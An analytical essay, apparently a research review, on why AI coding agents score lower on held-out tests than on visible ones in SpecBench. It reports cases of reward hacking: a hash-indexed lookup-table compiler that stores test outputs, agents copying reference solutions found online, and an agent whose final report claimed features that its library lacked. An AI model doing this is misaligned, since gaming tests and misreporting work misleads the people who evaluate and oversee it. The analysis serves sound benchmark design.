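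Splitting the gap also requires an accurate H1. With 100 new single-feature tests, a pass rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. Raising the rate to the fourth power multiplies a small error by 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9, so the baseline has a standard error of about 9 points. The held-out score has a standard error of about 5 points for a suite of 93 tests, SpecBench's average. Combining the two errors gives the remainder a standard error of about 10 points, so a remainder of 15.6 points in a single program could be due to chance.

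### Where the split can mislead

The baseline assumes that features fail independently, which is often untrue. Suppose the 10% of failures all come from table names that contain spaces, and that such names break every SQL keyword. In a combined query on one set of tables, the four keywords then either all work or all fail. The expected pass rate rises from 65.6% to 90%, the conjunction loss disappears, and the remainder grows from 15.6 points to 40.

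*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports very strong clustering of failures in another setting, where two agents handled each task in turn, over 18,000 tasks in all. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. A single model that writes all the features of a program may also misread the specification in the same way each time, although features are not separate agents.

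The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, a standard result in probability, limit the rate at which all the parts work (the joint rate), however the failures cluster. If k parts work at an average rate of H1, the joint rate is at most H1 and at least kH1 − (k − 1), or zero if that is negative. For four parts at 90%, the joint rate must be between 60% and 90%, so the conjunction loss is between 0 and 30 points. The program in the example scored 50%, which leaves at least 10 points that neither overfitting nor conjunction can explain. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the lower limit is often useless. With four parts, it reaches zero once the average rate drops to 75%.

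The value of k is partly a matter of judgement. The toy query uses four keywords, but it also counts rows and matches column names across two tables. If those two operations count as features, k is 6, the baseline falls to 53.1%, and the remainder in the example shrinks from 15.6 points to 3.1. Overlap between the single-feature tests has the opposite effect, making the baseline too low and the remainder too small. A test of HAVING already needs SELECT and GROUP BY, so H1 includes some of their failures, and raising it to the fourth power counts those failures more than once.

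Combined tests also differ in how many features they need, so the baseline should be calculated for each test and then averaged. If half of the tests need two features and half need six, the average baseline is 67.1%, compared with 65.6% if they all need four. This correction is much smaller than the uncertainty about what counts as a feature.

The remainder can be negative, as in the last two rows of the table. In a real case from Fang and colleagues' data, a model answered 73% of ten-part yes-or-no questions correctly against a baseline of about 62%, probably helped by guessing. In SpecBench, a negative remainder could mean that failures cluster, or that the combined tests use each feature in easier ways than the single-feature tests do.

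The remainder also includes failures caused by mistakes in the tests. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examined maths problems that a model failed even though it could solve each step separately. When another model reviewed these cases, it attributed 22% to 29% of them to grading or format errors, depending on the model tested.

Held-out tests with new requirements have a similar effect. Of the 299 held-out tests for the C compiler, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected nothing would fail all 61 and lose 20 points. If the new single-feature tests covered only valid programs, H1 would be 100% and all 20 points would look like a failure to combine features.

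Checking tests one by one avoids the baseline, so it doesn't require choosing a value for k or assuming that failures are independent. For each held-out query, a researcher could test each part separately on the same tables. If every part passes but the full query fails, the failure is what Fang and colleagues call an interference error. *AgentCoMa* (2025) used this kind of check on questions that combine a common-sense step with an arithmetic step. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model had solved both steps separately. However, the check would still count a failure caused by an unstated requirement as an interference error.

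### Why a small gap can mean a bad program

Suppose one program passes 100% of the visible tests and 80% of the held-out ones, and another passes 50% and 45%. The first has a gap of 20 points and the second a gap of 5, yet the first scores higher on both suites. Dividing the held-out score by the visible score also favors the second program, because 45/50 is 0.9 and 80/100 is 0.8.

In SpecBench's C compiler task, Opus 4.6's 186,000-line compiler, known as Claude's C Compiler, scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. The incomplete 7,900-line compiler scored 53% and 43%, a gap of 10 points. The incomplete compiler has the smaller gap even though it scored lower on both sets of tests.

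The held-out score cannot be negative, so the gap cannot exceed the visible score. Zhao and colleagues write that Δ = 0 indicates no hacking, and this is true of the C compilers that did not work and had gaps of zero. But a search loop that minimized the gap would accept these compilers, so the held-out score is a better guide for choosing between programs. The gap measures how much a developer who had only the visible score would overrate the program.

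The gap can also change while the program stays the same. For example, a database might pass every single-feature test and 65% of combined tests, whether visible or held-out. If the visible suite contains only single-feature tests, the gap is 35 points. If an equal number of combined tests is added to that suite, the visible score drops to 82.5% and the gap to 17.5 points. This effect could explain part of the fall from 35 points to 9 on SpecBench's SQL task. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to agents fixing the interactions between features, which is plausible because the agents now had failing tests to work from. Held-out scores from before and after would show how much the databases improved.

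### What each explanation predicts

Each possible cause of the gap produces a different pattern in the four cells. The predictions below assume a single cause, but a real program may have several. The Vc column assumes a new run in which the agent also has combined tests.

| Explanation | V1 | H1 | Vc | Hc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | High | Near zero | High | Near zero |
| Selection on the visible score | High | Somewhat lower than V1 | High | Lower than H1, as small faults multiply |
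| Code written feature by feature | High | High | High, once the agent has failing tests to fix | Low |
| Real difficulty in combining parts | High | High | Low | Low |
| New requirements in the held-out tests | High | High | High, if the added tests reveal them | Low on the tests concerned |

H1 separates the first two explanations from the other three. Stored answers would push it close to zero, while selection alone would usually lower it by a few points. For example, a program that handles 95% of single-feature cases has about a 10% chance of passing 45 visible tests in a row. Among 20 such versions with independent faults, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes them all, and a search loop would keep that one. Its H1 would still be 95%, and its conjunction baseline for four features would be about 81%. Selection would then produce a gap of roughly 19 points without stored answers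 or any trouble combining features.

If H1 is high, Vc helps to distinguish code written feature by feature from difficulty with combining features. Once it has combined tests to pass, an agent that merely lacked a reason to connect its features should connect them, while one that finds the combination too hard should keep failing those tests.

On the tasks where extra visible tests barely changed the gap, the table suggests overfitting rather than the real difficulty that Zhao and colleagues infer. If combining the features were too hard, the agents would fail the added tests as well, and the visible score would drop. If half the visible tests combined features, a gap of 40 points would then shrink to about 20. A gap that stays at 40 suggests that the agents passed the visible combined tests but failed the held-out ones. Real difficulty could also leave the gap nearly unchanged if there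 were so few added tests that failing them hardly lowered the visible score. A separate pass rate for the added tests would distinguish the two explanations.

Code written feature by feature and held-out tests that add requirements missing from the specification produce the same pattern in all four cells. The program does well on single features, fails the held-out tests, and improves once the agent has tests like them. Pass rates can't separate these two sources, so someone has to check whether the specification required the behaviour in each failed test.

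## Programs that store answers and models that remember solutions

In coding benchmarks, "memorisation" can mean two things. A finished program can look up stored answers to the visible tests instead of computing them, or a model can reproduce somebody else's solution to the same task from its training data, which is a form of contamination. Stored answers widen the gap because they don't help on held-out tests, whereas a reproduced solution that works narrows it by passing both suites.

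### The lookup-table compiler

A C compiler translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. It normally splits the source text into symbols, works out their structure and then generates the instructions. In one SpecBench run, Codex skipped these steps. It used GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, to compile and run the visible test programs, and recorded what each one printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" around a table of those results.

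The table is indexed by hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and changing a single character almost always changes that value. Codex's program computes the hash of the C source it receives, finds the matching entry and writes a small assembly program that prints the stored output. It never analyses the C code. Zhao and colleagues report that the program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

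Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The AIDE search strategy favours versions with high visible scores, so it discarded the compiler and returned the lookup table. Other AIDE runs on this task had gaps of up to 99 points, which Zhao and colleagues also attribute to lookup tables.

A lookup table can pass some new tests. One that reported an error for every unfamiliar input could have passed the 61 held-out tests that use invalid programs, or 20% of the suite, without compiling anything. A lookup table's score on new inputs depends on how often its default response is correct. The default will rarely be correct if the expected output is a page of text, but it may be correct about half the time if the output is yes or no.

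### Why any new test exposes stored answers

A held-out test can catch a lookup table without combining features. Suppose a visible test is a C program that adds 2 and 3 and prints 5. If a tester changes the 3 to a 4, the output should be 6, but the table has no entry for the new text. Renaming a variable from x to y also defeats the table, and this change takes very little work because the expected output is still 5.

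A held-out score of zero doesn't prove that a program stores answers, since a compiler that crashes on every combined test would also score zero. Zhao and colleagues identified the lookup table by reading the code. A language model judge can also catch clear cases like this one, as it did in the EvilGenie experiments by Gabor and colleagues.

Partial storage is harder to notice. Suppose an agent kept the genuine 7,900-line compiler and added stored answers for the 47% of visible tests that the compiler failed. The program would then pass 100% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, a gap of 57 points. The median gap for AIDE runs on this task is 55, so this one would not look unusual, even though 47 of its 57 points would come from stored answers. If a tester renamed the variables in the visible tests, the visible score would fall back to 53%.

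Cuadron and Gupta (2026) point out in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that no benchmark based on running tests can stop a program from treating particular inputs specially. In their benchmark, coding agents carry out chains of 20 requests on real software projects, and all the grading tests are hidden, so the agents have no answers to store. An automated scan of 26,355 recorded runs, with a closer look at a sample, confirmed no case of an agent defeating the grader. SpecBench can't hide all its tests because it measures the gap between results on visible and held-out tests.

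### What a remembered solution does to the gap

If a model has memorized the complete source code of a good SQL database, its copy passes both the single-feature tests and the combined tests, because the original programmers made the features work together. The gap between the two scores is zero, even though the model has designed nothing. Partial memorization has a smaller effect on the gap, as these invented scores illustrate.

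| What the model remembers | Visible | Held-out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 98% | 60% | 38 |
| A complete working program | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers to some held-out tests | 98% | 70% | 28 |
| Answers to the visible tests only | 100% | 60% | 40 |

Only memory of the visible tests widens the gap, and it can hardly matter in SpecBench because the agent can already read those tests and run them repeatedly. Visible scores are also close to 100%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

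Recall could widen the gap further only by lowering the held-out score. For example, a tutorial on building a small database might handle only one table at a time. A model that reproduced the tutorial's code would pass the single-feature tests but fail held-out tests that involve several tables at once. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how a model trained on the code of excellent databases could still write a poor one.

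Many SpecBench tasks involve re-creating software with well-known public implementations, including GNU Make, Git and the machine-learning library tinygrad. Another task is to write an interpreter for Lox, a teaching language whose creator, Robert Nystrom, published a complete implementation in a textbook. If models remembered such code, the gaps Zhao and colleagues measured would be too small.

Recall could also distort the benchmark's two main trends. A model is more likely to remember a whole program of 5,000 lines than one of 50,000, so recall would shrink the gaps on small tasks and make the gap appear to grow faster with size. The Lox and tinygrad tasks are both under 10,000 lines, a group in which no gap exceeded 21 points. If more capable models also remember more code, some of their advantage on held-out tests may come from memory. Nobody has measured either effect on SpecBench.

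The C compiler task has another weakness: 150 of its 299 held-out tests come from a public collection, the GCC torture suite, and familiarity with those tests can narrow the gap. For example, Claude's C Compiler passes the whole suite, which its developers used throughout their work. It scored 83.3% on the held-out tests, or 249 of 299. If those passes include all 150 torture tests, it passed 99 of the other 149, or 66%. The gap on those 149 tests would then be 31 points, compared with the published 14.5. Most of its failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected. The compiler's exposure to the suite came from development, not training data, but training a model on the same tests would also narrow the gap.

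### Evidence that models remember benchmark solutions

The clearest evidence of contamination comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, each with a published fix. For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns to try to get them to reproduce the fix. GPT-5 could see the fix and might have revealed it, so another model checked the strongest cases for this.

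All three models reproduced original fixes. GPT-5.2 supplied the exact change to Django's login code from a fragment of one task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected pattern for valid usernames, with the right line numbers, from only a task's identifier.

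OpenAI also found a case where memory helped a model with tests it had never seen. The hidden tests for one Django task required the parameter `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. In a benchmark like SpecBench, such knowledge would raise the held-out score. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its contamination was rarer and milder. It later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

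These examples prove that models remember solutions, but they don't show how much the memories raise scores. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, looked for an effect in a setting close to SpecBench's. They gave 13 models a specification and an empty directory, had them build 186 programs, and scored the results with hidden tests. To detect copying, they divided the code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens, the words and symbols of a programming language, and calculated

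containment = (runs in the model's code that also occur in the original) / (all runs in the model's code)

For three Claude models, containment was above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each, with highs of about 98%. These programs were largely copies of the originals. Yet the models' success rates on those tasks differed from their rates on the other tasks by only −0.6, +5.3 and +9.6 percentage points. Because each model had so few high-overlap tasks, each difference has a standard error of roughly 10 points, so a moderate benefit from copying remains possible.

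Cuadron and Gupta reached a similar result by another method. They showed each model the first 40% of a piece of a published code change and had it write the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 continued 19% of the pieces almost word for word, while the GPT, GLM and Kimi models did so for less than 2%. But Opus 5.5 did not do measurably better on the projects it had memorised. Its success rate on them was 4.6 points lower than on other projects, with a 95% interval from 17.6 points lower to 7.9 points higher.

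Opus 5.5 could reproduce 27 of the pieces exactly, but its own solutions to the corresponding requests contained only 20% of the original lines on average. A model can therefore write a different solution even when it can reproduce the published one, so a memory test that prompts for the original text will overstate how much the model relies on recall when it works on a request.

The evidence suggests limited copying by the models in SpecBench. Opus 4.6 never exceeded 33% containment in E2E-SWE. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding-agent tasks, Opus 4.6's successful code-restructuring changes scored 0.51 and 0.68 on two measures of similarity to the reference, where an exact copy scores 1. However, Git and GNU Make are much better known than most projects in these benchmarks, so their code probably appears more often in training data.

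Text comparisons also miss solutions that a model remembers but reproduces with different code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares behaviour instead. A model receives a function's signature, meaning its name and inputs, and writes the function. A coding agent then checks whether the new function produces the same output state as the training function for any given input. This is a better test for SpecBench because a model could remember a database's design without its exact code.

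*ReproBAIT* (2026), which has agents rebuild AI tools for biology from research papers, compared code and searched the agents' transcripts for remembered details. A language model judge found clear signs of recall in 7 of 72 attempts and suggestive signs in 17 more. One tool accounted for 17 of these 24 flagged attempts. Exact code overlap was low even on that tool, averaging at most 6.3% for any combination of model and condition. Some flags may be false, because they were slightly more common when the agents had the full paper to draw on. Still, the uneven spread across tools suggests checking SpecBench for recall task by task, since an average could hide heavy recall on a few famous programs.

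### Solutions looked up during an evaluation

An agent with internet access can look up a published solution instead of remembering it. Several audits in 2026 found agents doing this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a model that copied reference solutions on 351 tasks it had solved. When access to GitHub was blocked, the model still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 make up about 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

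Cursor's audit likewise found drops of 14 and 21 points for two newer models after it blocked access to published fixes. But Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports a drop of less than one point for Opus 4.6, the model SpecBench used. Opus 4.6 behaved differently when asked to rebuild an existing program. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave it the finished program and its documentation, allowed internet access and told it not to cheat. A panel of language model judges flagged 21% of its tasks for cheating, mostly for looking up source code. The rate is approximate because the judges often disagreed. The result is still relevant to SpecBench, whose tasks are much more like rebuilding a known program than fixing a bug.

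Confirmed cheating was less common in some newer models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined tasks that agents had passed on the original SWE-Bench Pro. They confirmed cheating, often through access to reference solutions, on 24% of these tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The models ran under different conditions, so these rates are not a reliable ranking.

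Looking up a complete solution affects SpecBench's gap in the same way as remembering one. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define a separate measure for shortcuts of this kind:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

Here S_exploit is the score an agent gets with a shortcut, and S_intended is its score on the same task without one. Where Shao and colleagues could compare the two, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. An agent that downloaded a complete database could have a G near 1 and a SpecBench gap of zero, because the copied program would pass both suites.

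### How much each can explain, and how to check

Stored answers can account for a single program's entire gap, but they account for little of the average gap unless many programs use them. If 2% of programs were lookup tables with gaps of 97 points, they would add about 2 points to the mean. Lookup tables would have to make up 44% of Claude Code's programs to produce its average gap of at least 43 points on their own, and Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits are rare. Contamination can add almost nothing to the gap and may well hide part of it, though nobody has measured how much.

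Different changes to the tests or the task would reveal each kind of memorisation.

| Change | If the program stores answers | If the model remembers a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables in the visible test inputs and rerun the finished program | Visible score collapses | No change |
| Rename features in the specification and tests, then run the agent again | Gap stays large, as the agent can store the new answers | Little change, as the model can rename them too |
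| Change how some features behave, then run the agent again | Gap stays large | Gap probably widens |
| Use a task newer than the model's training data | Gap stays large | Gap is wider than on similar older tasks |

Changing a feature's behaviour is more informative than renaming it. Suppose a new specification makes HAVING remove the groups that meet its condition, whereas ordinary SQL keeps them. An agent working from memory would fail the visible HAVING test and correct that code. It might still leave the ordinary rule in place elsewhere, such as in nested queries, and then fail the held-out tests. If the visible and held-out scores were 98% and 60% on ordinary SQL but 98% and 45% on the altered version, recall could have narrowed the gap on ordinary SQL by up to 15 points. The true figure might be lower, because unfamiliar rules also make the task harder for a model that remembers nothing.

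ProgramBench shows how such changes can make results harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues had models write each program in a different programming language from the original, expecting this to prevent direct copying. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, but those of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%. More of the programs were in Python, which may have suited some models better than the language they would otherwise have chosen.

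A model cannot recall a task newer than its training data, but testing with such a task also requires an older one of similar size and difficulty for comparison. New tasks also soon predate the training cutoffs of later models. Of the 4,404 distinct requests in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, published in November 2026, only one was newer than the earliest training cutoff among the models whose cutoffs they compared.

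## Code written feature by feature, and search that selects it

Most of the programs that do badly on SpecBench's held-out tests contain working code for each feature rather than stored answers, and many fail because the pieces don't share the data they need. Zhao and colleagues call this feature isolation and describe it as the most common failure they found. An agent can write such a program without trying to cheat. A search loop that ranks programs by their score on the visible tests may keep it, because a better-built program would score no higher.

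### Shortcuts need no intent

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. An image classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues point to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including animals. The definition also applies to code that an agent writes, where a shortcut is a rule in the program that works on the cases the agent had feedback on and fails elsewhere.

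Shortcuts arise because many programs can pass the same tests. Zhao and colleagues list four things that the SQL databases they inspected had no common way of handling: finding the column a name refers to, aliases (short names that a query gives to tables), the columns of joined tables, and the counts and sums kept for each group. If an agent can write each of these in a narrow or a general way, and both ways pass the visible tests, then 2⁴ = 16 designs pass those tests and only one is general in all four.

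An agent's choice among the 16 is biased toward the narrow version, which is usually shorter and so is often the first to pass. After that, the agent has no failing test to fix. Rewriting the code to be general would take more work and might break tests that already pass.

### The SQL database, step by step

The earlier example query can be written with aliases, e for employees and d for departments:

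```
SELECT d.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees AS e JOIN departments AS d
  ON e.dept_id = d.id
GROUP BY d.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
```

A database has to run this query in a particular order. JOIN comes first and produces three rows, which pair Ana and Ben with Sales and Cleo with Legal. GROUP BY gathers them into a Sales group of two and a Legal group of one. HAVING removes Legal, and SELECT returns the name and count of the remaining group. Each step works on the previous step's output, so it needs a record of which columns that output has and which table each column came from.

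The table shows how code for each step could pass its own simple test and still break this query. The details are invented except for the failed column lookup in GROUP BY, which Zhao and colleagues found in a real program.

| Step | Narrow version that passes its own test | What happens in the full query |
|---|---|---|
| JOIN | Returns the combined rows without recording which table each column came from | Later steps can't tell an employee's name from a department's |
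| GROUP BY | Looks up the grouping column in the query's first table | The employees table has no department names, so the query ends in an error |
| HAVING | Goes back to the original table and counts the rows again | The original table has no department names to count by |
| SELECT | Matches column names exactly as the table defines them | It doesn't recognise `d.name` |

Some of these faults give wrong answers instead of errors. If both tables have a column called `name` and the program ignores the prefix `d.`, it may group by the employees' names, which makes three groups of one person each. HAVING then removes all three, and the query returns nothing when it should return Sales with a count of 2. A user could easily mistake the empty result for a correct one.

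The usual remedy is a single record of the columns currently available, with each column's table and alias, which every step reads and updates. All the keywords can then use one lookup routine. This decision affects the whole program, and it is easier to make at the start than later, when four separate pieces of code already pass their tests and would all have to change.

The program that Zhao and colleagues inspected, which passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, had no such record. They write that this was "not the agent deliberately reward hacking" and that it emerges naturally when an agent works through checks on individual features. The gap on this task shrank when they made some combined tests visible, which supports their explanation. To estimate how common the problem is, they sorted programs into four groups: genuine solutions, feature isolation, missed edge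 cases and deliberate exploits. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more feature isolation than stronger ones. However, distinguishing feature isolation from a missed edge case takes judgement, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how well independent readers agreed.

### A demo that passes while the library sits unused

In a tightly controlled Microsoft experiment, *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), agents put their code where the tests would exercise it. Their task was to rebuild a data table, a sortable grid common in web applications. The original used React, a framework for web interfaces, and the agents had to rebuild it in another framework, Angular, as a library that other programmers could include in their applications. The original program served as the specification, so the agents had no ambiguous prose to misread.

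The researchers wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour. Behaviour on screen can only be tested in a running application, so the tests operated a small demo that was supposed to use the library. Agents with access to the tests saw each test's name and whether it passed, but never its code. Two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made three attempts under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs.

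| Condition | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs whose demo bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Access, with a warning that the tests were not the goal | 6 | 161 to 222 | 2 |
| Access, with looser instructions | 6 | 221 to 222 | 5 |

Agents without access to the tests wrote real but incomplete libraries. Scores were nearly perfect with access, but in seven of the 12 runs the demo contained its own copy of some of the table's functions. One of these runs produced no library, just a single file of 1,758 lines, yet the agent's closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished parts. The one low score among the runs with access, 161, came from an agent that wrote a genuine library but never ran the tests.

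Ma and colleagues checked four functions in each run: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid with the keyboard. Across the seven runs, the demo bypassed the library in 20 of the 28 cases. In eight of those, the library had no working code for the function. In the other 12, it had code that nothing used, which the researchers confirmed by replacing it with a version that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after this change. In an Opus 4.7 run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

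Ma and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the tests were correct and a proper library would have passed them all. The tests could not detect whether the code was in the library or only in the demo. More tests of the same demo would not have detected this, even tests that combined sorting with selection, because the demo's own copy might handle both correctly. SpecBench's gap could therefore be close to zero for a product that lacks what the user asked for. A tester would have to build a second application on the library to detect the problem.

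The experiment covers one task and two agents, and six runs per condition are too few to show that the warning helped. The two sets of instructions also differed in several ways. But access to the tests had a clear effect. It led the agents to fix dozens of behaviours they had otherwise missed, but in most runs with access it also led them to put less of their code in the library.

### Three search loops

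SpecBench goes beyond a single agent run with an outer search loop that chooses between versions of the program. Zhao and colleagues describe these versions as a tree, with the stub code as the root and each new version branching off from the one it modifies. They compared three search loops.

*Linear* is the simplest method. Each step modifies the latest version, and the loop returns the last one, whatever its score. The method comes from the programmer Geoffrey Huntley, who calls it "Ralph Wiggum".

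*Autoresearch* also follows a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released it in March 2026 for experiments on training small language models. Fortune (2026) quotes his plan to extend it from one agent on one path to many in parallel, and his suggestion that it could be applied to any metric reasonably efficient to evaluate.

*AIDE* searches a tree of code versions. At each step it picks the most promising version and has the agent draft, debug or improve the code. The agent sees the versions that led to the chosen one but not the branches beside it. Three of SpecBench's four authors also helped develop AIDE.

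In an invented example, an agent writes three successive versions of a program that score 70%, 100% and 95% on the visible tests and 50%, 45% and 60% on the held-out tests. Linear returns the third version, with a gap of 35 points. Autoresearch returns the second, with a gap of 55 points, although the third is the better program. If the last step had broken the program instead, Autoresearch would have been the safer choice.

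Perfect visible scores, which are common in SpecBench, can also cause a search to discard better code. Suppose a version of the SQL database passes all 15 visible tests, and the agent then rewrites it around a shared record of columns. The rewrite also passes all 15. A loop that replaces its best version only when the score rises will discard the rewrite, even if it handles every combined query, whereas Linear would keep it.

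The results don't consistently support selection by the outer loop as the main cause of the gap. If it were, Linear should have the smallest gap with every agent, because it selects nothing. With Codex, Autoresearch had the largest gap, as expected, but AIDE, which also selects on visible scores, had the best held-out scores. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap, and the other two loops did better on the held-out tests. With Claude Code, the choice of loop made little difference.

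Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search strategy affects the gap less than the model does. Each pairing of agent and loop had well over a hundred runs on average, but these covered only about 30 tasks, so small differences between loops may not carry over to other tasks. There is stronger evidence that the gap doesn't require outer selection, since it persisted under Linear. But even under Linear, the agent runs the visible tests within each step and decides which of its own edits to keep, so all three loops involve some selection.

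### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

Selection can produce a gap even when all the candidates are equally good and the held-out tests are no harder than the visible ones. Suppose an agent writes ten programs, each of which would pass 80% of all possible single-feature tests. Their scores on any particular suite will vary around 80% by chance. If the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. Its expected score on new tests of equal difficulty is still 80%, so picking the top scorer creates a gap of about 8 points.

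For a normal distribution, a table from the University of Washington gives the expected maximum of ten values as 1.539 standard deviations above the mean. The best program should therefore score about

80 + 1.539 × 5 = 87.7%

on the visible tests. On a fresh suite it should score 80%, because it was lucky and not better. The gap is 7.7 points. A spread of 5 points is realistic for this pass rate, as 59 independent tests, SpecBench's average number of visible tests, would give a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 59), or 5.2 points.

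The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. On average, the best of two looks 2.8 points too good, the best of 20 looks 9.3 points too good, and the best of 39 looks 10.8.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves a related limit. If the random errors in the scores have mean zero and no heavier tails than a normal distribution with standard deviation e, then the highest score among K candidates overstates that candidate's true quality by at most e√(2 ln K) on average. With ten candidates and e = 5 points, the limit is 10.7 points. It holds even when the candidates differ in quality, because the selected candidate's error can't exceed the largest error among them.

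When they do differ, selection also finds better programs. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard result for this case. Let q be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, e the standard deviation of their luck, and κ the expected maximum from the table, 1.539 for ten candidates. If quality and luck are independent and normally distributed, then on average

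real advantage of the winner = κq² / √(q² + e²)

overstatement = κe² / √(q² + e²)

Here the real advantage is measured against the average candidate. With e = 5 points and ten candidates, the results are as follows.

| Spread of true quality (points) | Apparent advantage | Real advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 |

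Selection is worthwhile when the candidates differ a lot and there are enough tests to tell them apart. It is nearly useless when the candidates are all alike, even though the winning score looks just as good.

This kind of luck can raise a SpecBench score only so far, because a score can't exceed 100%. If a program would pass 98% of all single-feature tests, luck can add at most 2 points to its score on the visible ones. For luck to explain gaps of 40 points or more, it would have to hide many faults in single features, or the few it hides would have to cause far more failures in combined tests.

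AIDE chose the lookup-table compiler over a genuine one because the lookup-table compiler scored far higher on the visible tests. Luck does not explain this choice, since repeating those tests would have given the same result every time. Better measurement can correct errors caused by luck, but a search loop can still prefer a systematically worse program if that program is built around the visible tests.

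### How large the effect is in practice

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model received the current instructions and four of their failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of examples. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying banking queries and solving school maths problems. They scored the results on 600 held-out examples of the same kind.

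The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 examples for selection, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. SpecBench's SQL task has only 15 visible tests, so an overstatement this large would matter there. However, SpecBench's programs are nearly perfect, which leaves less room for luck than instructions that score well below 100%. These experiments had no features to combine, so the excess corresponds to the first part of the split given earlier, the loss between seen and unseen tests of the same kind.

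After the first round, most rewrites made things worse, and only 4% to 39% improved on the version they replaced, depending on the setting. A loop that keeps whatever looks better will accept some harmful rewrites and report each as progress. None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did better than plain keep-if-better over whole runs. Using more examples for selection always made the reported score more accurate. It also improved held-out results on question classification, but not on the maths problems.

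The remedy that worked corrected the reporting but not the selection. It scored the first and current versions on 64 examples not used in the search, which removed the bias on average, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Luck and specialisation can occur together, as in the optimisation tasks of *AgentSWE*, where most of the gain on development cases disappeared on held-out ones. In 19 of the 25 runs, the selected version led the runner-up by at most one development case, so luck could easily have decided the choice. *AgentSWE* also reports that 14 runs produced versions specialised to the task categories the agent could see. In nine runs, the selected version did better than the starting version on the development cases but worse on the held-out ones.

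*cua-speedrun* (2026) gives an extreme example. A coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could test its methods on data from six models, but the researchers withheld data from a seventh. Across 34 candidate methods, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

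Warning the agent does not remove the problem. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which applied this kind of loop to data on Quran recitation, the researchers told the agents that a held-out set existed and that memorising the visible data would not transfer. In three short runs with Claude, of 7 to 12 experiments each, the error on held-out data was still 1.6 to 2 times the error on the data the agent had optimised against.

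### What happens as the search goes on

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each step of a run and found no reliable decline. A decline would be expected if agents began with crude, isolated code and later joined it up. They report the typical gap, averaged over the middle half of runs, and the 90th percentile. OpenCode had the largest typical gap for most of the search. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps, which grew in later steps. The 90th percentile stayed high throughout and often increased.

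Part of any such increase is expected. An early version that passes 30% of the visible tests and 15% of the held-out ones has a gap of 15 points. If it later passes 100% and 60%, the gap has grown to 40 points, even though the program is far better. Runs may also have had different numbers of steps, in which case the last points on the curve describe only the longest runs. Held-out scores at each step would show whether the programs were getting worse on the held-out tests or just improving faster on the visible ones.

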